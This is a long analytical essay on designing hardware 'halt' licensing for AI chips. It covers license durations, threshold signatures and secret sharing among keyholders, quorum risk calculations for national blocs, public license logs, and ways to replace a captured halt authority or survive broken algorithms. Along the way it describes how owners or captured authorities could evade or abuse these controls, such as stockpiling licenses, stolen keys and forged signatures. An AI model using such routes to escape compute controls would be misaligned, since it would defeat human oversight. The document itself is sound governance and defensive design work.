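| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | 260 |

A failure as long as Firefox's, which lasted up to 21 hours for most users, would stop some chips with one-day licenses but none with one-week licenses. A failure as long as the Chromecast outage would stop chips with either license.

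Renewing more often helps a little. If chip 7 renewed its three-day license every 12 hours, it could survive any outage of up to two and a half days. But a chip can't distinguish a broken connection from a refusal to renew, so the longest outage that every chip can survive will always be shorter than the longest time a chip could run after a halt.

The right license length depends on what the halt is for. A week's delay would matter little for stopping a training run that takes months, but it would be far too long if an AI system were already attacking other computers. The OpenAI procedure that Axios described gives staff 30 minutes to identify a false alarm, and to match that speed the Office would need licenses of about half an hour. Any longer fault in Geneva would then stop every chip worldwide that relied on the Office. For emergencies, combining longer licenses with a command to stop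 would make more sense.

Power cuts are also a problem for the embedded off-switch. Because a block's allowance returns to zero when the chip restarts, a long license helps only while the power stays on. If a storm cut off both electricity and communications in Nairobi, chip 7 couldn't restart on a backup generator, even if it had six days left before the outage. Its owner couldn't keep a spare license either, because the license would have to match a number that the chip hadn't generated yet. Numbered licenses would allow spares, but every spare would delay a halt.

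Designers could make accidental halts less harmful by letting chips with expired licenses do some work. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, a research organization, in which such a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. For a hospital, that would be little better than a complete stop, while someone with a million expired chips would still have the equivalent of 10,000 licensed ones. Petrie and colleagues propose a more selective "bill of rights", a baseline of permitted uses that no authority could revoke. It could cover small groups of chips, or particular AI models that the authorities had approved as safe, so a data center running only approved models might never need a license.

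That would protect ordinary users from accidents and political pressure. But if the authorities approved a model and later discovered that it was dangerous, they couldn't force owners to install a corrected baseline.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing as a "controllable pause button" for governments or international bodies. The same license length wouldn't suit every chip. The Office could allow 30 days for a chip that schedules hospital appointments and one day for a chip in a cluster training a new model. But neither the embedded off-switch nor the 2024 firmware license checks what a chip is doing, so the Office would need inspectors or the owner's report to know which length to grant.

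## How many keyholders should be able to start or stop the chips?

If m of n keyholders must sign each license, any n − m + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing. Raising m makes improper licenses less likely but improper halts more likely. If the keyholders belong to a few national blocs, the number of blocs that must agree matters much more than the number of people.

Petrie recommends a quorum of independent parties but doesn't say how large it should be. The odds in the examples are inferences based on the 5% rate of dishonesty in ICANN's one-in-a-million claim.

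### Splitting the key

Three Crypto Officers' cards unlock the root key, but no card contains any part of it. The whole key is inside one HSM, so anyone who defeated that device's protections would have the key without a card.

Secret sharing divides the key itself. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) begins with eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Doing this with ordinary padlocks would take 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

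Shamir's solution needs only one number per person. If the secret is 5 and any two of three keyholders should be able to recover it, we can draw a straight line that starts at a height of 5 and climbs by a random amount, say 3, with each step to the right. After one, two and three steps its height is 8, 11 and 14, and each keyholder gets one of these numbers. The first two keyholders can see that the line climbs 3 per step, so they subtract 3 from 8 and get 5. The first keyholder alone can't do this, because lines that start at different heights can all reach 8 after one step.

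Shamir replaces the line with a parabola to require three keyholders, and with a polynomial of degree m − 1 to require m keyholders. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes every possible secret equally likely to someone with too few shares.

ICANN uses secret sharing only for the key that protects its backups. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, one of the options NTIA considered in 2008, would have applied it to the root key. Several organizations would each have held a fragment of the key, and some or all of them would have combined their fragments to rebuild it.

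Even with secret sharing, the whole key is in one place at two moments. The first is when someone creates the key and hands out the shares. Ingemarsson and Simmons, in *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, noted that every earlier scheme relied on a person or device that all the participants trusted completely, and proposed a way to avoid this. The second moment is when the keyholders sign, because they must put their shares into a device that rebuilds the key. A dishonest operator could make the device keep a copy.

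Threshold signatures address the second problem. Each keyholder's computer uses its share to calculate part of a signature, and the computers assemble the parts "without combining the private/secret key in any single place" (Brandão and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*). The keyholders can also generate the key jointly, so that nobody ever has all of it. The resulting signature can be interchangeable with an ordinary one, so chip 7 could check it with the same circuit.

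The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not yet standardized any of these methods. By October 2026 NIST had gathered 60 preliminary proposals for threshold and related techniques. Several covered ECDSA, the algorithm in Petrie's main design, and others covered ML-DSA, which is meant to resist quantum computers. The full submissions are still to come.

Threshold signatures could also give keyholders a say over individual licenses. ICANN's volunteers have no similar say over what Verisign signs each day. A computer in Nairobi could hold Kenya's share of the Office's working key and help sign licenses automatically until Kenyan officials told it to stop.

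### The blocking rule

If a signature needs m of n keyholders, at least n − m + 1 must refuse in order to block it, because that leaves only m − 1 to sign. With seven keyholders, five can block a signature that needs three, and three can block one that needs five.

If an Office required five of seven signatures for everything, any three keyholders could block an action by refusing to sign. Under halt by lapse, they could stop every chip by blocking licenses, whereas under halt by order they could prevent any chip from being stopped.

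Shamir pointed out this trade-off between a majority's power to act and a minority's power to block. The Ethereum blockchain has a working example. Many of its transactions go through separate systems called rollups, which rely on software to prove that their results are correct. Some rollups also have a security council that can override the software if it fails. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) describes a standard under which at least six of the council's eight members must agree to an override, and at least three of the eight must come from outside the organization that runs the rollup. Three members are enough to block an override (8 − 6 + 1 = 3), so the outsiders can stop the organization from overriding the software.

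Buterin assumes that each member has a 10% chance of failing, either by signing something wrong or by not signing something right. The chance that at least six fail, enough to force a wrong result, is 0.0023%. The chance that at least three fail, enough to block a necessary override, is 3.8%, more than 1,600 times higher.

A keyholder can also block a signature by taking part dishonestly. In basic secret sharing, one false share produces the wrong key. The other keyholders would see that the signature had failed, but not who had caused the failure. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) describes a method that can recover the right key despite s false shares if 2s more people take part than the quorum requires. With a quorum of five out of seven, all seven would have to attend to correct a single false share. Brandão and Peralta require the threshold schemes submitted to NIST to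 be provably secure against participants who cheat in this way.

Licensing can also have longer-lasting effects than blocking. Keyholders who block licenses have to keep refusing to sign, and replacing or persuading them would let the chips restart. A corrupt quorum might need to meet only once, if it could sign enough licenses in one session to last for years.

### Seven independent keyholders

Suppose the Office has seven keyholders, and each has a 5% chance of going wrong, meaning that they would sign an improper license or refuse a proper one. If they are independent of one another, the chance that exactly three go wrong is:

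35 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>4</sup> = 0.36%

The 35 is the number of ways to choose three people from seven. Adding the chances that exactly four, five, six or seven go wrong brings the chance that at least three do to 0.38%, or about 1 in 270. The chance that at least five go wrong is 0.0006%, or about 1 in 170,000.

If licenses need three signatures, the risk of an improper license is 0.38% and the risk of an improper halt is 0.0006%. With five signatures, the risk of an improper license falls to 0.0006% and the risk of an improper halt rises to 0.38%. With four, both risks are 0.019%.

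These figures depend on the keyholders' independence. If the keyholders are independent, five might be a good choice, since the risk of an improper license almost disappears and the risk of an improper halt is still well below 1%.

### Three national blocs

Now suppose that three of the seven keyholders come from one bloc of countries and two from each of two others. Each bloc's government can direct its own keyholders, so keyholders from the same bloc act together. Each bloc has a 5% chance of going wrong.

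With a quorum of three, the largest bloc can license chips on its own. The two smaller blocs can also do it together, since they have four shares between them. The risk of an improper license is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05<sup>2</sup> = 5.2%

This is 14 times the figure for independent keyholders.

With a quorum of five, the largest bloc needs one of the others to license a chip, and the two smaller blocs can't do it without the largest. The risk is:

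0.05 × (1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup>) = 0.49%

That is still small, but about 800 times the figure for independent keyholders. The risk of an improper halt is now 5.2%, because the largest bloc can stop every chip by keeping its three keyholders at home.

Nobody knows how likely a government is to misuse its shares, and the chance would surely rise in a crisis. But regardless of the 5% figure, the largest bloc could license alone under one rule and halt alone under the other.

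Keyholders will probably act in blocs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers letting each state divide its votes on chip rules among several independent representatives, but says states would probably make them vote together. Buterin warns that council members may collude, or that someone may coerce or hack them all in the same way. Requiring some members to come from outside the main organization reduces this danger, but Buterin considers it far from a perfect solution.

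### One share for each bloc

The Office could give each of the three blocs one share and require any two to act, so that no bloc could license or halt chips alone. Each risk would be 0.73%, the same as with seven shares and a quorum of four, because in that scheme any two blocs hold at least four shares and no single bloc does. Extra keyholders from the same bloc would not add protection against its government.

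The table compares this with the alternatives, on the assumption that each bloc has a 5% chance of going wrong:

| Rule for signing a license | Risk of an improper license | Risk of an improper halt |
|---|---|---|
| Any one bloc | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Three of seven shares | 5.2% | 0.49% |
| Two of three blocs | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| Five of seven shares | 0.49% | 5.2% |
| Every bloc | 0.01% | 14.3% |

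Requiring two of three keyholders gives the lowest combined risk, but two blocs, if allied, could refuse licenses for all of the third bloc's chips.

A bloc that feared this might insist that every license carry its signature. Simmons, who worked at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, gives the example of a treaty that permits an action only if two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team agree, so extra Americans can't substitute for a missing Russian.

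The Office could build such a system by making its key the sum of three secret numbers, one for each bloc. Each bloc would then divide its number among its team. Simmons notes in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* that each country could choose its own internal rule.

These teams protect a bloc against individual mistakes and betrayal. If every bloc had one keyholder with an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one bloc improperly blocked a license would be 14%. With three keyholders per bloc, any two of whom could sign, it would be about 2%. The teams wouldn't help if a bloc's government ordered all its keyholders to refuse.

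Under halt by lapse, if every bloc must sign, any one of them can halt everyone's chips by withholding its signature. That seems an unreasonable amount of power to give any government over a license to run ordinary data centers. Requiring every bloc's signature makes more sense under halt by order, though each bloc could then protect its own rule-breakers by refusing to sign.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests the opposite rule for operating licenses, under which a signature from any one of a group of major states is enough. All of them would then have to agree to disable a chip. This would strongly protect against political halts, but each state could license its own forbidden projects, so the lock would work mainly against smugglers and other groups that no major state wanted to support.

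For changes to the rules that flexHEG devices enforce, the same paper's preferred option is to require every approver's signature. Each approver would be a major state or a group of states, such as several smaller ones sharing the role. The paper also describes a system in which k of n votes are enough, but predicts that major states would demand enough votes to block a change on their own. It gives that number as n − k, which is one too few. Under a five-of-seven rule, a state with two votes could not block a change, because the other five votes would be enough to pass it.

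### Pausing, halting and restarting

With one license key and one quorum, the Office can't choose separately how hard it is to halt chips and how hard it is to restart them. A signed stop command with its own quorum would not make halting harder, because keyholders could still halt the chips by letting licenses lapse. To make halting harder, the Office would have to make it easier to keep chips running.

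Aarne and Petrie's idea of letting some of the approvers extend existing flexHEG rules offers a way to do this. If the Office had two license keys, any three of seven keyholders could use one to renew a license before it expired, but it would take five to use the other to restart a chip after its license ran out. Halting a running chip would then require five keyholders to refuse renewal, the same number needed to restart it.

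The weakness is that three keyholders could keep a dangerous chip running. With the three national blocs, the largest could do so alone. Aarne and Petrie describe a version of this problem in which all the approvers agree on stricter rules, but a few secretly extend the old rules for their own data centers. They suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so the device can't sign two conflicting versions of the rules. How to build such a system is still an open question.

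The embedded off-switch would also need changes, because it doesn't distinguish between a chip the Office halted and one that lost power. If a storm in Nairobi cut the power to chip 7, the chip would need five signatures instead of three.

Emergencies call for a different arrangement because a quorum may take too long to assemble. Some people object to the six-of-eight rule for rollups for this reason, and Buterin's answer is to let any single council member delay withdrawals for one or two weeks, which gives the others time to act. *Stage 1 requirements update*, a proposal from L2BEAT, a group that assesses rollups, describes two approaches in use. Only a majority of its council can pause the network Arbitrum One. The Superchain, a family of networks, has a central pause that expires automatically, and only the council can change the underlying system.

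The Office could likewise let any keyholder pause chips for, say, three days. The pause would end without anyone's signature, so no keyholder could make it permanent by refusing to sign. But if each of seven independent keyholders had a 5% chance of misusing this power, the chance that at least one would misuse it is about 30%. The seven could also pause the same chips in turn, stopping them for three weeks, so the Office would have to limit how often the same chips could be paused.

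A pause would work best as a command to connected chips, because withholding licenses for three days would have no effect on a chip whose current license had a week left.

### When keyholders lose their shares

The International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, had to cancel an election in 2025 because it couldn't decrypt the result. Three trustees each held part of the key, all three parts were needed, and one trustee lost theirs (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). The association decided to repeat the election with a rule that any two of the three parts would be enough.

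The new rule would work with one share lost, but it would also let two trustees collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. A commenter on Schneier's post suggested requiring three of five shares. Collusion would then still take three trustees, and the system would work with up to two shares lost.

The association could hold another election, but the Office couldn't easily replace a key built into millions of chips. If licenses needed five of seven shares and three were lost for good, no one could sign another license. IANA plans for the loss of five or more of the seven shares that protect its backups, and it can recover because its HSMs normally still contain the complete keys. A threshold system that never puts the whole key in one place has no complete copy to recover from.

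The keyholders can replace the whole set of shares without changing the key, as long as enough shares survive. In Shamir's method, they draw a new curve that starts at the same height, so the chips' public key stays the same and a thief can't combine old shares with new ones. Former keyholders still have to destroy their old shares, because any five of them could otherwise rebuild the key. A yearly check like IANA's would help the Office notice losses while enough shares remain to replace the set.

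The Office could also give a second set of seven recovery shares to different people, with any five shares from that set enough to rebuild the key. If each keyholder had an independent 5% chance of losing their share, the second set would cut the risk of losing the key for good from 0.38% to 0.0014%. But it would also give thieves a second group to corrupt, which would roughly double the risk of improper licensing.

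To reduce that risk, the Office could make the recovery shares useless until someone released one more piece. Simmons describes such a system for a missile battery. Its twelve officers couldn't launch a missile even if they pooled all their shares, but once a superior commander sent the missing piece, any two of them could. The commander could later withdraw this authority, because the missile would switch to a new code. A chip with one fixed public key couldn't switch to a new one, so anyone who kept a copy of a rebuilt halt key could keep using it.

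Recovery shares could also let other countries overrule a refusal. If Kenya withheld its share to stop a dangerous chip, the other governments could declare the share lost and use the recovery set. Kenya could prevent this by requiring that only a Kenyan team hold the backup of its share.

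## Could chips stop trusting a captured halt authority?

Manufacturers could build chips that switch to a new halt authority when their owners deliver a message telling them to switch. This would work much better against an authority that wrongly stops chips than against one that wrongly licenses them. Owners would gladly deliver the message to end an unfair halt, but they would have no reason to deliver it if it cut off licenses they were never supposed to get.

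Suppose one government has taken control of the Office in Geneva. It might refuse licenses to Kenya's data centers for political reasons, or quietly license a forbidden project. When a certificate authority fails, browser makers have to find out, decide what to do and change what their software accepts. All three steps would be harder with chips. Designers of chip locks have written little about replacing a halt authority, so the license log, the successor keys and the risk figures in this comparison are inferences from their designs and from browser makers' practice.

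### A public log of licenses

The Office could record its licenses in public logs, as certificate authorities do with their certificates under Certificate Transparency. Each entry would give the chip's number, the amount of work allowed and the date. Under halt by order, the Office would also log each stop command.

Petrie and colleagues argue that authorities should ideally be able to prove which licenses they have and have not issued. A license itself proves that the Office issued it, but proving that the Office did not issue one is harder. Petrie and Aarne discuss the same problem for software updates and think the proof would probably require evidence from every device that holds the private key. That evidence would not cover a stolen copy of the key.

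A log could fill the gap if chips refused every unlogged license. If chip 7 had no recent entry, that would be good evidence that it had no current license, no matter who had the key. This would help with what *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls the "missing chips problem", in which a government claims to have lost chips it is secretly using. Other governments could check that nobody had licensed the chips since they disappeared. The Office could also compare the log with its own records every day. Any extra entry would mean someone else was using its key.

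Halts by lapse are harder to record because the Office stops signing licenses. A gap in chip 7's entries would not prove a halt, since the owner might have switched it off. Owners would therefore need a way to log their requests, and the Office would have to log either a license or a signed refusal within, say, a day. A tribunal could then see whether the Office had refused Kenya's request or ignored it.

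### Proof without a connection

Chip 7 could require proof that a license had been logged and check it without a network connection, much as a browser relies on the signed timestamps in a certificate. A log operator in Singapore, for example, would publish the license and sign a receipt, and the chip's owner would deliver both to the chip, on a USB drive if necessary. The chip would need the log operator's public key as well as the Office's. Each security block could check the receipt with the same circuit it uses for the license, so it would not need to be much bigger.

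With the embedded off-switch, each license would also have to contain the chip's ID, and the blocks would have to check it. As designed, a license matches a random number and doesn't name a chip, so a dishonest Office could log chip 7's ID next to a license for a chip in a secret data center.

Five years of the log would fit on a single disk if each chip's renewal added one 200-byte entry. In Petrie's example, a million chips renew their licenses twice a day, so the log would grow by 400 megabytes a day and reach about 730 gigabytes after five years. Separate entries for all 1,000 blocks on each chip would take 1,000 times as much space.

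The harder problem is that the chip has to rely on the log operator. An operator who conspired with the Office could sign a receipt without publishing anything, and an offline chip couldn't tell. Requiring receipts from two of three operators in different countries would make this less likely, but any two operators could then stop every chip by refusing to sign, which would make them keyholders. The log would also need a method of distrust, because a chip with the operators' keys fixed in its circuit could not drop an operator as browser makers can.

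### What the log would reveal

If the entries were readable, anyone could count the chips in use each day. Someone who also had the manufacturer's sales records could count each customer's chips. Even without those records, 100,000 license requests within minutes of a power cut would reveal the size of a data center. AI companies would not want their competitors to know this, and armies would probably refuse to buy the chips.

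The Office could publish only a hash of each license, adding a secret random number to the license before hashing it. It would give that number only to the owner and to inspectors. If the Office left out the number, an outsider could hash a likely license for each of the million chips and look for matches. The public would still see the total number of licenses but not who had them.

Secret logs would be a bigger problem for licenses than for certificates. Google wants to find any false certificate for google.com, and public logs let it look. But the owner of a chip with an improper license benefits from it and won't report it. The people it endangers are elsewhere, so someone other than the owner has to be able to read the log entries. Governments could send inspectors to read each other's logs. The inspectors would learn how many licensed chips each country was running, but a government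 might accept that in return for the same information about its rivals.

### Who would play the browser maker's part?

Browser makers have an incentive to stop trusting bad certificate authorities, because users want protection from those authorities and can switch browsers if a maker judges badly. Nobody in the AI chip business has quite the same incentive.

In some designs, the chip's designer could make chips stop trusting a captured authority. But Petrie is wary of letting chip makers decide on licenses because they fear bad publicity, and the same fear would make them quick to drop an authority that halted their customers and slow to drop one that was too lenient. Nvidia already opposes kill switches. It is also an American company, so the US government could order it to keep or replace an authority.

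The chip's owner is the worst candidate to decide when a chip should stop trusting the Office. A browser's checks protect its user, whereas a chip lock restrains the chip's owner. If owners could reject the Office on their own, they could escape any halt. A company ordered to stop a dangerous training run could declare that the Office had been captured.

That leaves a coalition of states. If the states that ran the Office also judged it, a majority that had captured it could block its removal. The judges could instead be states that host many chips but have no share in the halt key, such as Kenya. They would suffer from unfair halts but also have reason to fear an accident at someone else's data center. They seem the best choice, though they might struggle to make foreign chip makers comply.

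They would also need to agree on what evidence would justify removal. Someone who has a stolen key can easily prove it by signing a message, as the researcher who discovered eMudhra's weak keys did with each of them. Political capture is much more open to dispute. The United States might call the Office captured if it licensed a Chinese military data center, and China might say the same if the Office refused the license. Google could remove Entrust for repeated failures and broken promises because it needed nobody else's agreement, but a coalition would have to agree on its grounds for removal before the first dispute.

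### Where the Office's public key is stored

Where the manufacturer stores the Office's public key determines whether a chip could stop trusting the Office as easily as a browser stops trusting a certificate authority.

| | Embedded off-switch | 2024 firmware license | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the public key | The chip's circuit | Firmware | Firmware |
| Who could replace the Office | Nobody | The chip's manufacturer | A quorum, for example of states |
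| Could the owner refuse the change? | There would be no change to refuse | Yes | Only until the current version expired |

Petrie would put the embedded off-switch's public keys in mask ROM, memory whose contents are part of the circuit's physical pattern. If the keys were instead written into the chip after manufacture, somebody could write the wrong ones, by accident or on purpose. Mask ROM prevents anyone, including the chip's owner, from replacing the Office's key.

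The only complete remedy would be new chips. A manufacturer could probably change a key in the pattern faster than it could design a new lock, but the old chips would still be in use. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that an older generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. The captured Office could continue to license or halt the old chips throughout that time.

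In the 2024 design, the firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before it starts. This gives the manufacturer final authority over the chip, because it could issue new firmware that replaces the Office's public key or omits the license check. Petrie warns that an attacker could steal the manufacturer's signing key or get an employee to add a backdoor. Even perfect custody of the halt key would not protect against either.

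The owner also has to install the new firmware. Petrie's design includes a counter that stops a chip from going back to older firmware, but only after the owner has updated the chip. An owner who was getting improper licenses from the Office would not install firmware that rejected them. Petrie and Aarne suggest forcing updates by having each license specify the oldest firmware version it works with. That would not help against a captured Office, because the Office writes the licenses and could keep naming the old version.

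FlexHEG's firmware would expire, so an owner could not keep a chip running indefinitely by refusing updates. If the states that approved updates replaced the Office in the next version, chips with the old version would stop when it expired. But those states could also stop every chip by withholding updates. They would therefore be a second halt authority with power over the first, and Kenya would have to ask the same questions about them as about the Office.

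A majority could capture this group as well. Under Petrie and Aarne's proposal, an update could change who approves later updates and how many votes they need. Suppose five of seven states must approve. Five of them could pass an update that removed the other two and lowered the requirement to three out of five, so that three states could then control the chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some kinds of update could require more votes than others, which would make such a takeover harder. To guarantee this protection, designers would have to put the rule where no update could change it, but then nobody could correct a mistake in it.

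*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) lists the effects of changing the voters as an open question. It also leaves open what to do if someone steals or deletes a key that signs updates.

### Nowhere else to go

Symantec's customers could switch to other certificate authorities, but a chip that recognizes only the Office has no other authority to use. Under halt by lapse, a chip that rejected the Office would stop permanently. Under halt by order, it would keep running and accept no more stop commands from anyone.

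There are options between these extremes. A chip without a license could run at reduced capacity, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, but FlexHEG's baseline of permitted uses would help more, because a captured Office couldn't take those uses away. Chip 7 could keep running approved medical models during a dispute, while a company under a halt order could not resume training a dangerous model. *International Security Applications* predicts that major states would still find it unacceptable to be shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely. They would want another authority to turn to.

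### Several authorities on one chip

A manufacturer could give each chip the public keys of three authorities. If a license from any one of them were enough, Kenya could go to another authority when the Office refused. But owners would look for the most lenient authority, and a captured authority could license any chip in the world. Browsers had the same weakness when they accepted DigiNotar's certificates for Google.

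Requiring two of the three, as with the national blocs, would protect against one captured authority but not a second, and with keys fixed in the circuit, nobody could remove the first. Suppose each authority has a 5% chance of capture each year, independent of the others. The chance of capture within five years is then 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 22.6%, for each authority. The chance that at least two of the three fall is:

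3 × 0.226<sup>2</sup> × 0.774 + 0.226<sup>3</sup> = 13%

If states could replace any captured authority at the end of each year, two would have to be captured in the same year to do harm. The chance of that at least once in five years is 3.6%. The 5% is only an illustration, but in this example replacing captured authorities removes almost three-quarters of the risk.

### Separate keys for separate batches

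A manufacturer would need at least 100 batch keys for a million chips to keep one stolen key from unlocking more than 10,000, which is roughly the scale of misuse that Petrie most wants to prevent.

Batches could also make it less disruptive to abandon a key. *International Security Applications* suggests giving each customer a random mix of devices, so that nobody can buy an entire compromised batch. If manufacturers did this, and the Office stopped using one of its 100 keys after a theft, each large data center would lose only about 1% of its chips. But the thief could continue to license chips from that batch, because those chips would still accept the stolen key.

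This offers little protection against capture, because whoever controlled the Office would have all 100 keys. Dividing the keys among several authorities would limit what each could do, but each chip would still depend on a single authority.

### Advance notice

Chips could apply a cutoff date, as Chrome does, and keep using licenses the Office had already issued while refusing later ones. This would give honest owners time to arrange licenses from another authority, but it would also give a captured Office time to sign years' worth of licenses for its friends. Petrie suggests regulators could prevent stockpiling by demanding proof that a chip has used its old licenses, but a captured regulator would not ask for it.

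Requiring notice might make it safer to let owners leave an authority. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", in which owners commit their chips to a set of rules for a fixed time and cannot cancel early. Owners could promise to renew well before the end, so that others would have some warning if one of them planned to leave. An owner might also have to obey the Office for 90 days after giving notice. A company could not then escape an urgent halt by leaving. But under halt by lapse, Kenya could not quickly escape an unfair halt either, because the Office could refuse to license its chips for the whole 90 days.

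### A successor key

A manufacturer could also put a successor's public key in each chip from the start. Once a chip received a valid license from the successor, it would permanently reject the Office's key. The domain name system had a similar spare key during its latest change of root key. A different group would have to hold the successor's private key, or whoever captured the Office might get both private keys.

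If the Office unfairly halted the data center in Nairobi, the successor could license the center's chips, and the owner would gladly deliver the licenses. But if the Office was licensing a secret project, the people running it would never give their chips a license from the successor, so those chips would continue to accept the Office's licenses.

Designers could avoid this problem by limiting each key to a range of license numbers, as the Office's working keys are. A chip might contain five public keys, with the first valid only for licenses 1 to 365, the second for licenses 366 to 730, and so on. If each license allowed at most one day of work, each key would last for a year of use. A separate group of states would keep the later private keys offline and give the next one to whichever authority it trusted. The US government had similar power over ICANN until 2016 because it could decline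 to renew ICANN's contract.

If a government captured the Office, the chips it favored would stop within a year of use, without anyone having to send them a message, unless the group handed over the next key. The blocks would need permanent memory to count their licenses, and Petrie estimates that 2,000 bits per block would cover five years of daily licenses.

The group could misuse this power by withholding the next key from an honest authority, which would stop every chip as it reached the end of the current key's range. Losing the key would have the same result. A year is also a long time to leave a captured Office in charge. A shorter range for each key would reduce the delay, but the group would have to guard more keys and meet more often.

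### When the algorithm fails

A quorum, even one of all seven keyholders, gives no protection if someone finds a way to forge signatures from the public key alone. An attacker could read the Office's public key from any chip and sign licenses without a smart card, a hardware security module or any keyholder's help. The license log would fail too if its operators signed their receipts with the same algorithm, because the attacker could forge those as well.

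This concern became more pressing on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had independently discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep the internet secure. These flaws are as old as the methods themselves. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer American standards meant to resist quantum computers.

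A chip designer can't tell from this whether a particular older algorithm is safe. A chip could leave the factory with an unknown weakness even if its designers chose a respected algorithm and its keyholders made no mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned, but a company with a million locked chips could not change the chips' circuits.

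The NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, had warned about this kind of hardware three days earlier. It said that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in components from which a device's other security checks start, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Owners may have to replace the hardware instead. The NSA wants buyers to insist on cryptographic agility, which includes enough spare processing power and memory for future algorithms. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concluded that agility had become the real measure of readiness, rather than faith in any single algorithm.

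That is good advice for most devices, but it creates a problem for a halt key. A chip that can adopt a new algorithm must accept signed instructions to do so, and whoever signs those instructions can change how the chip verifies halt commands. If attackers broke the algorithm protecting the updates, they could install their own firmware, so Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures for updates.

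### Several algorithms on each chip

Petrie's embedded off-switch would deal with the problem without an update or the owner's cooperation, by mixing security blocks that use different algorithms. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks, divided equally among four algorithms. An attacker who broke one algorithm could license 2,500 blocks, but the other 7,500 would remain unlicensed, and the chip's results would be wrong.

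Some of the blocks could use a symmetric key, a secret shared by the block and the Office. If all 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips worked this way, the Office would have to keep a billion secret keys. At 256 bits each, they would fill only 32 gigabytes, so a thief could carry them all on a memory stick. The Office would also need them constantly to answer requests, so ICANN's methods for guarding one offline key would not be much help.

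Petrie also sketches a block with no cryptography. The block and the Office share 10,000 secret bits, and for each license the block uses a random number to request 50 of them. After about 100 monthly licenses, an eavesdropper would know at most half the secret bits and would typically have to guess 25 of the 50 in a new request. Trying all of the roughly 34 million combinations would take about a year with a one-second delay per guess. Petrie assumes that the chip does not restart often, since every restart would require another license and reveal more of the secret.

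Mixing algorithms works well for halt by lapse, because an attacker has to break every algorithm to get the chip running. It could make halt by order less safe. If each kind of block obeyed its own stop commands, an attacker who broke the weakest algorithm could stop the whole chip. Designers could require every stop command to carry signatures from two different algorithms, but each block would then need circuits to check both. Under halt by lapse, each extra kind of block also adds a key that the Office could lose, and permanently losing any one of these keys would stop the chips.

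Governments might also disagree about which algorithms to trust. *International Security Applications* mentions speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. China might suspect the same of newer American standards. The United States could choose the algorithm for some blocks and China for others, so that a secret flaw in one country's algorithm would not be enough to unlock the chip.

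A chip's algorithms would have to be chosen before manufacture. If later discoveries broke all of them, governments would have to find and replace the chips, including any that their owners had hidden.
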